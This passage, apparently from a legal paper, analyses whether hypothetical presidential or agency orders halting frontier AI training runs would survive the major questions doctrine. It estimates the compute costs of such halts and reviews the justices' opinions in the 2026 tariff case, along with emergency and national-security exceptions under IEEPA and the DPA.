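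The rent on AI chips is a similarly rough proxy for the cost of a training halt. If, as before, a chip rents for $2 an hour and a cluster of 25,000 chips takes about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations, the computing for that run costs 25,000 × $2 × 24 × 116, or about $139 million.

If Order C left the same cluster idle for 30 days, the lost computing would be worth 25,000 × $2 × 24 × 30 = $36 million. With ten times as many chips, the loss would be $360 million, which is still less than 1% of the figure in *Alabama Realtors*.

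For Order B, the main unknown is how many chips developers would otherwise use for runs above the threshold. If they would use one million, a 180-day halt would idle computing worth 1,000,000 × $2 × 24 × 180 = $8.64 billion. The halt would have to idle about 5.8 million chips for the figure to reach $50 billion.

A calculation from capital spending gives a similar result. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and equipment. Suppose the industry has $400 billion of AI equipment that loses its value evenly over five years, and large training runs use a quarter of it. The equipment loses $80 billion of value a year, or about $39 billion in 180 days. The quarter that Order B idles loses roughly $10 billion in that time.

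Both calculations depend on assumed numbers. They overstate the cost because the chips wouldn't stand idle. Order B forbids only large training runs, so developers could use the chips to answer customers' questions or train smaller models. But the calculations leave out what developers lose when their next models arrive late. If those models would have brought in an extra $100 billion a year, a 180-day delay would cost about $49 billion in revenue, though developers would save some expenses and might recover some of the sales later. Neither calculation includes falling share prices, canceled data centers or customers who switch to foreign developers.

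So Order B could plausibly cost from a few billion dollars to more than $50 billion. The lower end might still be enough, because in *West Virginia* the Court relied partly on compliance costs that it described only as "billions". But a government forecast in that case also projected that the plan would reduce GDP by at least $1 trillion by 2040. A judge might use the industry's yearly investment as a proxy for the cost, much as the Court used rental assistance, and conclude without a precise estimate that the halt was plainly large enough.

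### Controversy

The FDA received more than 700,000 submissions on its tobacco proposal, a record for the agency. In *Nebraska*, the Supreme Court cited a newspaper's description of the public argument over student debt. Order B would surely cause a comparable argument, because it would determine whether an entire industry could build its next products.

Just Security's *The AI Action Plan and Federalism*, an analysis of the White House's July 2025 plan, argues that a federal agency's attempt to override state AI laws could easily be a major question, depending on its scope, partly because AI affects nearly every part of the economy. That reason applies less strongly to a halt, because businesses could keep using existing models during the 180 days. A halt also wouldn't have to override any state law. That matters because the Court objected in *Alabama Realtors* that the CDC had intruded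 on the landlord-tenant relationship, which states normally govern.

Order C could cost little and still be politically important, especially if the company accused the government of singling it out. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic concerned only two models, but it led to a bipartisan inquiry from House members.

### Novelty

The Court is suspicious when officials find a large new power in an old statute. OSHA had never imposed anything like the vaccine rule in its half century of existence. The CDC had mostly used its 1944 statute to quarantine people and to ban sales of animals that spread disease, such as small turtles carrying salmonella.

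Order B looks similar. No President has used IEEPA to stop American companies from developing a product in their own facilities. The Korean War limits on metals under the DPA are a closer precedent, but they left more metal for weapons, and administrations have rarely used the allocation power since the Cold War. The Supreme Court was especially doubtful in *West Virginia* because the EPA had relied on a "previously little-used backwater" of its statute, a phrase that fits the allocation power fairly well.

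The government's best answer is that frontier training is new. The *West Virginia* opinion quotes Justice Frankfurter's reasoning that officials probably lack a power if they would be alert to use it but never have. That inference is weak when they had no occasion to use the power, and there were no frontier training runs for a President to halt in 1985.

However, the Court has usually asked about past practice in more general terms. COVID-19 was also new, but in *Alabama Realtors* the Court asked whether any earlier rule under the statute had approached the size of the eviction ban. A judge taking that approach to Order B would ask whether Presidents had ever used these statutes to shut down a line of domestic research, and the government would have little precedent to cite.

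How novel Order C would be depends on the statute it relies on. The Commerce Department regularly writes to single companies about particular exports, so the form of the letter would be familiar. But using that power over training inside the United States would be new, even if the letter affected only one company.

### Expertise and the powers of Congress

The EPA's plan for coal required judgments about the whole electricity grid, and the agency had told Congress in a budget request that this took expertise it hadn't traditionally needed. The Court treated that as a sign that Congress hadn't assigned those judgments to the agency. The Court added that nobody would expect the Department of Homeland Security to set trade policy, even if doing so would reduce illegal immigration.

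This test is awkward to apply to Order B, because a President can draw on experts from every agency. A developer could instead argue that the DPA doesn't fit the problem, since it has officials decide where scarce resources should go, which has little to do with whether a future model will be dangerous. For Order C, the choice of agency matters more. The Commerce Department has expertise in advanced chips and their foreign buyers. The Federal Trade Commission's expertise is in consumer protection, so it would have more trouble explaining why Congress would want it to judge whether a partly trained model could help someone build a weapon.

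The Court also looks at what Congress has done about the same problem. Congress had several times considered and rejected similar carbon-trading schemes before the EPA adopted its plan. The CDC banned evictions after Congress let its own ban expire. In *Nebraska*, the Court noted that a single Congress had considered more than 80 bills on student loans.

Congress has been considering bills that would let the government restrict AI models, but it hasn't passed one. A developer would argue that Order B makes a decision Congress is still considering. This evidence is weaker than the evidence in *West Virginia*, since Congress hasn't clearly rejected a power to halt training, and bills often fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. But in *Nebraska*, the Court gave weight to bills that Congress had only considered.

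In *Learning Resources*, Roberts thought the need for clear words was especially strong because tariffs are taxes, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. A halt raises no revenue, so the government could fairly say that Order B takes less power from Congress than the tariffs did. This advantage is limited, because the eviction, vaccine and coal cases involved no tax and the government lost all of them.

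Mark and Scher also expect the doctrine to be an obstacle, and conclude that it would make a new statute necessary for a system of government approval for frontier AI, including approval to begin training. That supports treating Order B as major, since the approval system and Order B both cover the whole industry. It is weaker support for treating Order C as major, because Order C concerns a single run and sets up no general system.

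### The case for a short, narrow order

A government lawyer defending Order C would first argue that it is too small to raise a major question. On the estimates above, it would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and other developers would keep training. In *West Virginia* the Supreme Court reserved the doctrine for "extraordinary cases" and said that in an ordinary case the importance of the question has little effect on how judges read the statute. Agencies routinely order individual companies to stop doing something, and if every such order raised a major question, the doctrine would no longer be limited to extraordinary cases.

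The lawyer could also argue that a pause differs from a ban. When the Court struck down student debt cancellation, it declined to decide whether the Secretary could temporarily suspend payments, and said that a challenge to the suspensions might "involve different considerations". It also quoted Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, who had said that the President could postpone the debts but not forgive them. This suggests that the justices see a difference, though the Court did not rule that pauses are lawful.

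A rule can affect many people without raising a major question. On the day the Court blocked OSHA's vaccine rule, it allowed another that required vaccination for more than 10 million health workers at facilities in the Medicare and Medicaid programs, SCOTUSblog reported. The Court thought the second rule resembled conditions the government had long placed on those facilities. An agency issuing Order C should therefore look for a statute it has already used to stop companies from doing something similar.

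### Judging the power behind the order

A developer would answer that courts judge the power an official claims, even if he has used little of it so far. In *Brown & Williamson*, the clearest example, the FDA's rules let adults go on smoking, but the Court reasoned that a complete ban would follow if the statute covered tobacco.

The Court did the same in *Alabama Realtors*. The order in that case was due to last only two months, from August 3 to October 3, 2021. Justice Breyer, dissenting, emphasized that it covered only counties with high transmission of the virus, although by then more than 90% of counties qualified. The majority asked whether the CDC, on its reading of the statute, could also make companies provide free grocery delivery for the sick, or free computers so that people could work from home. The government had identified no limit except that the agency must consider a measure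 necessary.

*West Virginia* is similar. The EPA planned to reduce coal's share of electricity generation, but the Court worried that the agency could go further and force coal plants to stop generating electricity. The plan had never taken effect, so the justices were judging a claim of authority and forecasts.

In a case about Order C, a judge might ask whether the official could renew the letter every month and send the same letter to every developer. If he could do both, the statute lets him do everything in Order B, just more slowly. Renewal is a realistic concern. The CDC first scheduled its eviction ban to end in December 2020. After Congress extended the ban for a month, the agency extended it three times and then reimposed it three days after it expired.

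The developer's reply is strong, but it can't always succeed. Almost any broad regulatory power would look enormous if an official used all of it at once. The FDA can keep any unsafe drug off the market, yet nobody thinks blocking one drug is a major question, because Congress plainly gave the agency that job. The developer's argument works best when the government's reading of the statute has no natural limit.

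The government should therefore offer the court a limit. It could argue that the statute covers only training runs for which the agency has specific evidence of a particular danger, and that the agency must produce new evidence before each renewal. The limit would have to come from the statute, since the next official could abandon a promise. If the government could find such a limit, Order C would probably not raise a major question. But if its lawyers argued only that the agency may stop whatever it considers dangerous, a 30-day letter could raise nearly the same question as a 180-day halt.

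### Whether the danger counts

The government would want a court to consider what might happen without a halt. In the tobacco case, the FDA had found that smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. The Supreme Court accepted that the problem was serious, but held that, "regardless of how serious the problem," an agency can't go beyond the scheme Congress enacted. In *Nebraska*, the Court said the question was who had the authority to act, not whether anyone should.

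A grave danger could even count against the government. In *Learning Resources*, government lawyers defended the tariffs by citing supposed benefits of $4 trillion and $15 trillion, and Roberts treated those figures as evidence of how much power the President was claiming. Similarly, if the government said that Order B would prevent a disaster costing trillions of dollars, a judge might well add that sum to the stakes and would be unlikely to subtract it from the cost of the halt. Whether an emergency should loosen the doctrine is a separate question.

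The danger could matter more when a court decides whether to suspend the order during the lawsuit, because judges then weigh the public interest and the harm to each side. It still may not be enough to keep the order in force. In *Alabama Realtors* the Court agreed that the public had a strong interest in fighting the Delta variant of COVID-19, but it let the ruling against the eviction ban take effect, partly because it thought the CDC was almost certain to lose. Judges might be more reluctant to let a developer with a less certain case resume a training run that officials called catastrophic.

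### Many factors and no weights

The Court hasn't explained how many of these signs a case needs or what to do when they conflict. Jacobi and Monast object to this, quoting the law professor Thomas Merrill's complaint about a "large number of variables of no specified weight" and comparing the result to a test of "I know it when I see it". A survey they cite found that many lower court judges seemed to choose from a "grab bag of factors" at their discretion.

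The disagreement has affected rulings on President Biden's requirement that federal contractors have their workers vaccinated. The Ninth Circuit held that the doctrine didn't apply to that kind of presidential action, while the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits held that it did. The Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision because the dispute had become moot.

Some lower courts have also used a list of signs of a major question from Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion in *West Virginia*. He asks whether the agency claims power over a matter of great political significance, seeks to regulate a significant portion of the economy, or intrudes on an area that belongs to state law. Jacobi and Monast think this list is even vaguer than the majority's and could apply to more government actions. Other judges treat novelty and a change in the agency's role as the most important signs.

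Jacobi and Monast would probably like to keep environmental rules that the doctrine has defeated. But the split over the contractor mandate is documented, and one federal appeals court has called the doctrine's outline "hazy". In *West Virginia*, the Supreme Court answered that the doctrine describes "an identifiable body of law" built up over many cases. That answer is partly fair, since judges often have to apply tests that nobody could reduce to a formula.

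Order B is novel, would be intensely controversial, and would stop an important activity across an entire industry while Congress was still deciding what to do. A judge could give each of these facts almost any weight and reach the same result. For Order C, the weight a judge gave each fact could decide the case. A judge who cared most about money would read the statute in the ordinary way because the order is small, but one who cared most about novelty might not, because an agency would be claiming for the first time that it could stop a company from training a model.

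## Two readings of the major questions doctrine and the justices who hold them

Once a court finds that a question is major, it must decide how clear the statute has to be. The justices disagree about this because they have different views of the doctrine's purpose. On the substantive-canon reading, the doctrine protects Congress's lawmaking power and can override a statute's most natural meaning. On the linguistic reading, it only describes how a sensible reader would understand Congress's words in context. Neither reading has majority support. The justices debated the two readings at length in *Learning Resources*, the 2026 tariff case that is the Supreme Court's main decision on what IEEPA allows.

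### The tariffs and the ruling

Early in 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs, which are taxes on imports. The drug tariffs were 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. The trade-deficit tariffs were at least 10% on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries. Trump changed the rates often. On consecutive days he raised the trade-deficit rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% and then to 125%, which brought the total tariff on most Chinese goods to 145%.

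Two small businesses sued in the federal trial court in Washington, and five others sued in the Court of International Trade, as did 12 states. Both groups won, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the cases together on February 20, 2026. It ordered the Washington case dismissed because such suits belong in the Court of International Trade. In the other case, it ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs.

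The government's argument depended on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in IEEPA. The statute lets the President regulate the importation of property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the government said that a tariff is one way to regulate imports. Chief Justice Roberts rejected this in a part of his opinion that Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined. He reasoned that a power to regulate something doesn't normally include a power to tax it. For instance, the Securities and Exchange Commission can regulate trading in shares, but the government conceded that it can't tax that trading. The government could not name any other statute in which "regulate" included taxing. IEEPA also lets the President regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute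 unconstitutional.

Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine in another part of the opinion. He wrote that the President was claiming an extraordinary power, needed clear congressional authorization for it, and had none. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part, so it doesn't bind lower courts as a majority opinion would.

The doctrine doesn't depend on those three votes, because majorities had already applied it in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*. The three dissenters in the tariff case also accept it, so six of the nine justices recognize the doctrine, though they disagree about when it applies and how much it requires.

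### Gorsuch's substantive canon

A canon is a rule that judges use to interpret statutes, and a substantive canon protects a value the statute doesn't mention. For Gorsuch, that value is Article I of the Constitution, which gives lawmaking power to Congress. In a concurrence, he compared Congress to a person who hires an agent, and executive officials to the agent. He argued that courts have long refused to let agents claim extraordinary powers based on general instructions.

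One of his examples is an English case from 1786. Parliament had given a company of knife makers broad authority to regulate its members, and the company adopted a bylaw that let its officials search workshops for shoddy goods. The officials seized some forks. The court held the seizure unlawful because Parliament had not expressly given the company the power to make people forfeit property.

An 1857 case from Cahaba, Alabama, is closer to a training halt. The town's charter let it license liquor sales and make whatever rules it thought necessary for good order. The town charged $1,000 for a license, which the court considered a ban in practice. The court held that the town needed an express power to prohibit sales. A developer could similarly argue that the DPA's power to allocate chips as the President deems necessary is not an express power to forbid their use.

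Gorsuch also gave a practical reason for the rule. If a court mistakenly reads a statute as giving the President a power, Congress will struggle to take it back, because the President can veto the repeal. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, since a President who wants the power will gladly sign a bill granting it. This argument is strong in principle but weaker when Congress is too divided to pass anything, because a mistaken ruling against the President could then last just as long.

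Gorsuch reads the doctrine as requiring specific statutory language, so general words are not enough even when their ordinary meaning covers what the President did. He denied that this amounts to a demand for magic words. IEEPA didn't have to say "tariff", he wrote, and a phrase such as "tax on imported goods" would have worked as well.

### Barrett's babysitter

Barrett set out the linguistic reading in her concurrence in *Nebraska*, the student debt case. She imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. The trip fits the literal words, but most people would say the babysitter had gone beyond her instructions.

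Barrett argued that people can reach this conclusion without a special rule against babysitters, because they understand instructions in context. Context can also favor the babysitter. If the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter, the trip would be fine. Less obvious clues might also be enough, such as the parent showing her where the suitcases are.

Barrett reads statutes the same way. The Constitution, which gives lawmaking power to Congress, is part of a statute's context, so a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. That reader will be skeptical when an official claims vast power under vague wording, but clues short of an express statement can overcome that skepticism. The judge then adopts the most natural reading, whichever side it favors.

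In the tariff case, she objected to Gorsuch's stronger rule. She doubted that judges have any authority to reject the most natural reading of a statute when that reading gives the President a power the Constitution allows Congress to give. She also wrote that the Court had not "(yet, anyway)" adopted the doctrine as a rule requiring Congress to speak with unusual clarity.

Gorsuch replied that the babysitter example works only because of the rule he favors. An amusement park is fun in any ordinary sense, and the trip might be acceptable if one parent had given the other the same instruction. The difference, he argued, is that the babysitter is using someone else's authority. He also argued that common sense can't explain the earlier decisions, because nicotine plainly fits the statutory definition of a drug and greenhouse gases do pollute the air, yet the agencies lost both cases.

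He is persuasive about those cases if common sense means only the everyday meaning of words. But Barrett answered that she had never claimed common sense alone explained every decision, and that she counts constitutional structure as part of the context. That makes their views fairly close, and she suggested that they may disagree only about how clear a statute must be.

Roberts wrote that both the separation of powers and a practical understanding of legislative intent support the doctrine, without choosing between the two readings. He quoted Barrett's *Nebraska* concurrence several times. Gorsuch joined the whole opinion and said that it applied his version of the doctrine.

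### Kagan's ordinary interpretation

Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, saw no need for the doctrine. She observed that IEEPA lists nine verbs and 11 kinds of dealing in foreign property, such as "use", "transfer" and "importation", which combine to give 99 things a President may do. A power to tax imports would be "the odd man out", because the other 98 don't raise revenue. Reading that power into the statute would also let a President escape the limits on rates and duration that Congress wrote into its tariff laws.

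Gorsuch accused her of using the doctrine while refusing to name it. She had relied on the size of the claimed power, the fact that no President had used it before, and common sense about how Congress delegates, which are among the main signs of a major question. He also pointed out that she had read similarly broad language generously when she dissented in the eviction, vaccine, coal and student debt cases.

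Kagan replied that she "almost" regretted to inform him that she was not a convert. She wrote that her method favors officials in some cases and not in others because Congress writes different kinds of delegation. In the earlier cases, she thought the Court had used the doctrine to override the best reading of the statute. In the tariff case, the best reading already went against the President, so the doctrine added nothing.

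A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, agreed with Gorsuch that Kagan had changed her position but added that he didn't seem to have persuaded anyone else. Another post on the blog, *An MQD Receipt Justice Gorsuch Overlooked* (2026), noted that Kagan and Sotomayor had once joined an opinion that expressly relied on the doctrine.

The charge of borrowing is partly fair, since both approaches consider novelty and scale. But Kagan uses them only to work out what a statute means and doesn't then require extra clarity. That difference would matter in any case where the President's reading was better but not certain. In this respect her method is closer to Barrett's than to Gorsuch's.

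Kagan also cited the committee reports on IEEPA in a footnote, and Jackson would give them more weight. The Senate report describes the 99 powers as a way to "control or freeze property transactions where a foreign interest is involved".

### Kavanaugh's dissent

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the words plainly covered tariffs. Dictionaries from the 1970s define "regulate" as to control or to adjust by rule, and a tariff controls imports. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10% tariff on almost all imports. When importers sued, his lawyers defended it under the same two words in IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act, and an appeals court upheld it in 1975. Congress used the words again when it wrote IEEPA in 1977, and Kavanaugh found it implausible that anyone then would have thought they excluded tariffs.

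He also found the majority's result odd. Everyone agreed that IEEPA lets a President block all imports from China, yet under the majority's reading he could not charge a $1 tariff on them. Roberts answered that a tariff is a different kind of power from a prohibition, not a milder form of it, because a tariff raises money for the Treasury.

Kavanaugh accepted that the tariffs were a major question and asked whether Congress had clearly authorized them. He considered four things:

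- whether the President was using an old statute for something nobody would have foreseen when Congress passed it
- how earlier administrations had read the statute
- whether the action fit the official's usual work
- whether the statutory language was obscure

*Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, in the California Law Review, describes this as a balancing test and notes that Barrett had listed very similar indicators in *Nebraska*. Kavanaugh thought all four indicators favored the President, and he also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs at all. Gorsuch thought three favored the challengers and agreed only that tariffs are within a President's usual work. He added that the four are useful clues but not a complete checklist.

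He wrote in a footnote that if the ordinary meaning of a statute doesn't cover an action, the government has already lost, so the doctrine never applies. This could matter a good deal for Order B, because a justice who would exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine could still rule against a training halt.

### One statute under three approaches

Suppose a statute lets the President "prohibit any transaction" during a declared emergency. He declares one and forbids developers to rent chips for any training run above 10^26 operations. Renting chips is a transaction, so the words literally cover the order. (A developer that owns its chips would have an easier argument against the order, because using one's own equipment isn't ordinarily a transaction.) The result would depend on the rest of the statute. The table gives the likely outcome for three versions of it, inferred from what each justice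 has written.

| What else the statute contains | Gorsuch | Barrett | Kagan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All its other powers concern foreign-owned property | Order fails | Order fails | Order probably fails |
| The President must report to Congress on any order that stops work across an American industry | Order probably fails | Order probably stands | Order probably stands |
| After "any transaction" come the words "including the training of AI models" | Order stands | Order stands | Order stands |

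The two approaches lead to different results only for the second version. The reporting requirement resembles the suitcases in Barrett's example. Congress would have had little reason to ask for such reports unless it expected Presidents to stop work across whole industries, so a reasonable reader would probably conclude that it granted that power. Gorsuch could answer that the grant is still a general phrase that might cover almost anything, and that Congress never specifically addressed training or computing.

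The choice between the two readings matters only when the President has the better argument but not a conclusive one. Judges don't put numbers on their confidence, but suppose one has considered all the context and is 70% confident that the statute authorizes the order. On the linguistic reading the President wins, because his interpretation is the better one. On the substantive-canon reading he probably loses, because a 30% doubt means that the authorization isn't clear. If the judge were only 40% confident, the President would lose on both readings. Neither Gorsuch nor Barrett has said how strong his argument would have to be.

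Kagan and Barrett could also disagree in a close case. Barrett starts by expecting Congress to keep the biggest decisions for itself, and that expectation could make the President lose a case he would otherwise narrowly win. Kagan considers how Congress usually delegates, but in the past she has been more willing than Barrett to accept broad statutory language as written.

### IEEPA's power to prohibit

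Order B doesn't have the gap that defeated the tariffs, because prohibiting the use of property is another of Kagan's 99 combinations. In the part of his opinion that six justices joined, Roberts gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what the statute allows. A government lawyer could fairly argue that the tariffs failed because they weren't the kind of control IEEPA provides, and that a halt is.

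The argument works for the verb but not for the foreign-interest limit. Order B could satisfy that limit for every developer only if "any interest" included small foreign shareholdings or imported chips. Gorsuch would probably call that phrase too general to support control of a domestic industry. Barrett would probably say that no reasonable reader of a statute about foreign property would expect it to reach so far. Kagan could reach the same result by ordinary interpretation. So the choice between the readings probably wouldn't change the outcome under IEEPA.

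A developer might go further and argue that even a power IEEPA names needs clearer support when a President uses it on a vast scale. Kavanaugh's dissent helps this argument, although he meant to criticize Roberts's reasoning about major questions. He warned that this reasoning, taken at face value, would presumably also bar import quotas, because quotas depend on the same two words as the tariffs. Roberts expressly declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports. The government would respond that only three justices adopted the reasoning Kavanaugh criticized, and that the majority treated prohibitions as normal uses of the statute.

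The readings are more likely to produce different results under the DPA. "Allocate" is a poor fit for a ban, but Barrett could give real weight to the discretion the Act gives the President and to the Korean War limits on metals. Gorsuch would also give some weight to that early practice, but he would probably want words showing the President may forbid an activity altogether. Kagan's earlier dissents suggest she might read the President's discretion generously, if she first accepted that idling chips is a way of allocating them.

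### The doctrine after the ruling

Five days after the tariff decision, Amar and Mazzone's *The Future of the “Major Questions Doctrine” and Executive Power* (2026) suggested that the justices' debate over the doctrine's legitimacy, foundation and scope might be the most lasting part of the ruling. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) sorts the justices into three camps by their votes on the tariffs and the doctrine. The Federalist Society's event page *Major Questions Doctrine* counts at least four distinct visions of the doctrine. The second count is more useful for predicting votes in a case about a training halt, because Gorsuch and Barrett voted together on the tariffs and might not do so again.

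Notice & Comment argues from the votes that a majority of justices require more than economic and political significance to trigger the doctrine, though for the dissenters that is normally enough. On that view, a developer challenging Order B couldn't rely on its cost alone. It would also have to show that the claimed power was new or that the statutory basis was doubtful, which shouldn't be hard. The post adds that the Court has never called the doctrine a clear-statement rule, which would require Congress to grant a power explicitly. Gorsuch disagrees, citing a series of decisions that demanded "clear congressional authorization".

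Lower courts can't settle this dispute. They have to follow *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, and the *West Virginia* opinion gives both justifications for the doctrine. A trial judge hearing a challenge to Order B could therefore adopt either reading and cite the Supreme Court for it.

The table below covers the nine justices who decided the tariff case. The last column is inference, because none of them has ruled on a training halt. If the inference is right, at least six would probably reject Order B under IEEPA, but the vote could be closer under the DPA.

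| Justice | Stated approach in the tariff case | What it implies for Order B (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Requires clear authorization, for reasons of both constitutional structure and legislative intent | Probably against, because the power is broad and no President has used it this way |
| Gorsuch | Substantive canon: general words can't support an extraordinary power | Very probably against under both statutes |
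| Barrett | Linguistic reading: the most natural meaning in context | Probably against under IEEPA, but more open to contextual clues under the DPA |
| Kagan | Ordinary interpretation, without the doctrine | Probably against under IEEPA, uncertain under the DPA |
| Sotomayor | Joined Kagan | The same as Kagan |
| Jackson | Joined Kagan and would also rely on committee reports | Probably against under IEEPA, because the reports describe control of foreign property, and uncertain under the DPA |
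| Kavanaugh | Accepts the doctrine, applies four considerations and would exempt foreign affairs | Uncertain: he reads emergency powers broadly, but a halt on domestic training has no precedent like Nixon's tariff |
| Alito | Joined Kavanaugh and wrote nothing separately | Uncertain, for the same reasons |
| Thomas | Joined Kavanaugh and wrote that Congress may freely delegate power over foreign commerce | Possibly against, because a halt restricts how American companies use their own property |

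## Whether emergency or national security lifts the doctrine

A government lawyer defending Order B could argue that the major questions doctrine has an exception for emergency statutes, for national security and foreign affairs, or for decisions that an elected President makes himself. If an exception applied, the President would need only the better reading of IEEPA or the DPA. No majority of the Supreme Court has accepted any of these exceptions, but three justices firmly support one for foreign affairs.

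### Emergency statutes

Congress writes emergency statutes in broad terms because it can't predict emergencies. If it had to name every measure in advance, a President would lack statutory authority to respond to a danger nobody foresaw.

The government argued in *Learning Resources*, the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case, that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. Chief Justice Roberts rejected that argument in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He relied first on *Nebraska*, the student debt case, in which the government had said that the "whole point" of a different emergency statute was to give officials discretion in unforeseen emergencies. The Court had ruled against the government in that case, and Roberts saw no reason to treat IEEPA differently.

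Roberts's other reason was that emergency powers are easy to abuse. He quoted Justice Jackson's 1952 warning that they "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. The government argued that courts can't review a declaration, and in practice Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end one. Roberts concluded that a Congress worried about losing its powers would use especially clear language if it meant to give a President unlimited ones.

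Gorsuch also cited an 1841 English case in which a mine's manager borrowed money on the owner's credit to deal with an emergency. The court held that authority to run the mine didn't include authority to borrow, even when the need was urgent.

Only three justices joined this part of Roberts's opinion, but the six-justice majority in *Nebraska* included Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, who dissented in the tariff case. Kavanaugh's dissent treats IEEPA's emergency purpose as evidence of what the statute's words mean, without proposing a separate exception for emergencies. Justice Kagan read the student aid statute in a similar way in her *Nebraska* dissent. The emergency argument could therefore still help a President as part of the statute's context, but it is unlikely to lift the doctrine.

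Even a statute that lets a President respond to a broad range of dangers can limit what he may do about them. IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement, for example, still applies when the threat is new. Declaring an emergency would add even less under Title I of the DPA, which a President can use without declaring one.

### Kavanaugh's national security argument

Kavanaugh first argued for a national security exception in a concurrence in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a dispute about a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. No other justice joined him. He wrote that the doctrine does not reflect "ordinary congressional intent" on national security or foreign policy, because Congress usually wants the President to have "substantial authority and flexibility" to protect the country. He added that the President has some constitutional power of his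 own in these areas. He developed the argument at length in the tariff case, where Thomas and Alito joined him.

The Court has given two justifications for the doctrine, and Kavanaugh argued that both are weak in foreign affairs. One is the separation of powers. The doctrine reinforces the constitutional limit on how much lawmaking power Congress may give away, but the Court has long applied that limit loosely to foreign affairs. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), it upheld a law that let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war with each other. It reasoned that Congress must often give a President more freedom abroad than would be acceptable at home. Kavanaugh argued that if the limit is weak in foreign affairs, courts have little reason to reinforce it there with a second doctrine.

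The other justification is a practical understanding of what Congress intends. Kavanaugh thinks this favors the President, because Congress has deliberately written broad foreign affairs statutes since the founding.

He relied on two precedents in particular:

- In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), President Reagan had suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the settlement of the hostage crisis. The Court found that neither IEEPA nor an older statute on hostages specifically authorized this. It upheld the suspension anyway, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements.
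- In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the military was holding an American citizen who had taken up arms with the Taliban. A 2001 law let the President use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those behind the September 11 attacks, but it didn't mention detention. The main opinion concluded that the law authorized detention, because capturing enemy fighters is a normal part of war.

Kavanaugh thought the government would almost certainly have lost both cases under the major questions doctrine. *Hamdi* is especially useful for defending Order B because the military was holding a citizen inside the United States.

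He also denied that his exception would leave Presidents uncontrolled, because Congress can write narrow statutes, which the Court has enforced even in wartime. Congress can also take powers back or refuse to fund their use, and either chamber can insist on limits before approving the money. Gorsuch's warning about presidential vetoes is the natural reply.

### What Roberts left open

Roberts accepted part of this, agreeing that Presidents have some independent power over foreign affairs and that Congress may intend to give them flexibility. But the government had admitted that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, because the Constitution gives that power to Congress alone. Roberts wrote that Congress would not give up its tariff power in vague words, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs."

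Government lawyers defending Order B would say that this reply covers only tariffs, and read literally, it does. But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate domestic and foreign commerce, so a developer could fairly argue that the same reasoning applies to a training halt.

Gorsuch proposed a more general rule, under which the doctrine would apply with less force where the President and Congress have overlapping constitutional powers, and with its usual force where the President depends entirely on Congress for his authority. On his account, *Hamdi* involved the President's command of the armed forces, and *Dames & Moore* rested partly on his power to make agreements with other countries. *Curtiss-Wright* concerned one class of goods and two countries, so Gorsuch didn't think it allowed Congress to hand over all its foreign affairs powers.

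Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, turns Gorsuch's rule into a test of whether the President would have any authority left if the statute failed. He applies it to the limits on exporting advanced chips to China. The President's military responsibilities support a plausible claim to authority over technology with clear military uses, but a much weaker one over civilian AI and cloud computing. A halt on domestic training would probably be harder to defend than the export limits, because it would apply even when nothing leaves the country.

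Kavanaugh objected that judges have never agreed on what makes a presidential power "inherent" or "independent", and he predicted chaos if the doctrine depended on those words. Del Terzo thinks the objection has some force, since a court might spend most of a case on the preliminary question of whether a power fits either term. But Kavanaugh's own test requires judges to decide what counts as foreign affairs, which may be no easier.

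### Whether a domestic halt is foreign affairs

The best argument for exempting Order B from the major questions doctrine would involve negotiations with another country. Suppose the President is negotiating with China for both countries to pause frontier training, and Order B is the American half of the bargain. Kavanaugh emphasized that Presidents use economic measures as bargaining chips, and that most foreign policy decisions have large effects at home. Gorsuch might also be receptive, because the Constitution gives the President power to negotiate treaties. But the power to negotiate a pause doesn't necessarily include the power to impose one on private companies.

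Without negotiations, the government would probably point to the risk of foreign spies stealing a finished model. Order B also cites IEEPA, which is plainly a foreign affairs statute.

Much of the argument on the other side comes from Kavanaugh's own reasoning. He noted that the tariffs applied only to foreign goods, whereas Order B stops Americans from using their own equipment in their own buildings. He also relied on a footnote in which Jackson distinguished internal from external affairs and relaxed the limits on delegation only for external affairs.

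Gorsuch also pointed out that climate change and COVID-19 both crossed borders, yet the Court applied the doctrine to government responses to each. If a danger's international reach were enough to make a case about foreign affairs, those cases would presumably have qualified too.

The government might do better to rely on the words "national security", which Kavanaugh used alongside "foreign policy" in 2025. A halt meant to keep a dangerous model from being built could be a national security measure even if no foreigner were involved. But a President could say the same about energy, medicine or food, and an exception that broad would leave little of the doctrine. A court would probably want some real foreign element, and a general fear of theft seems too weak to justify stopping every large training run.

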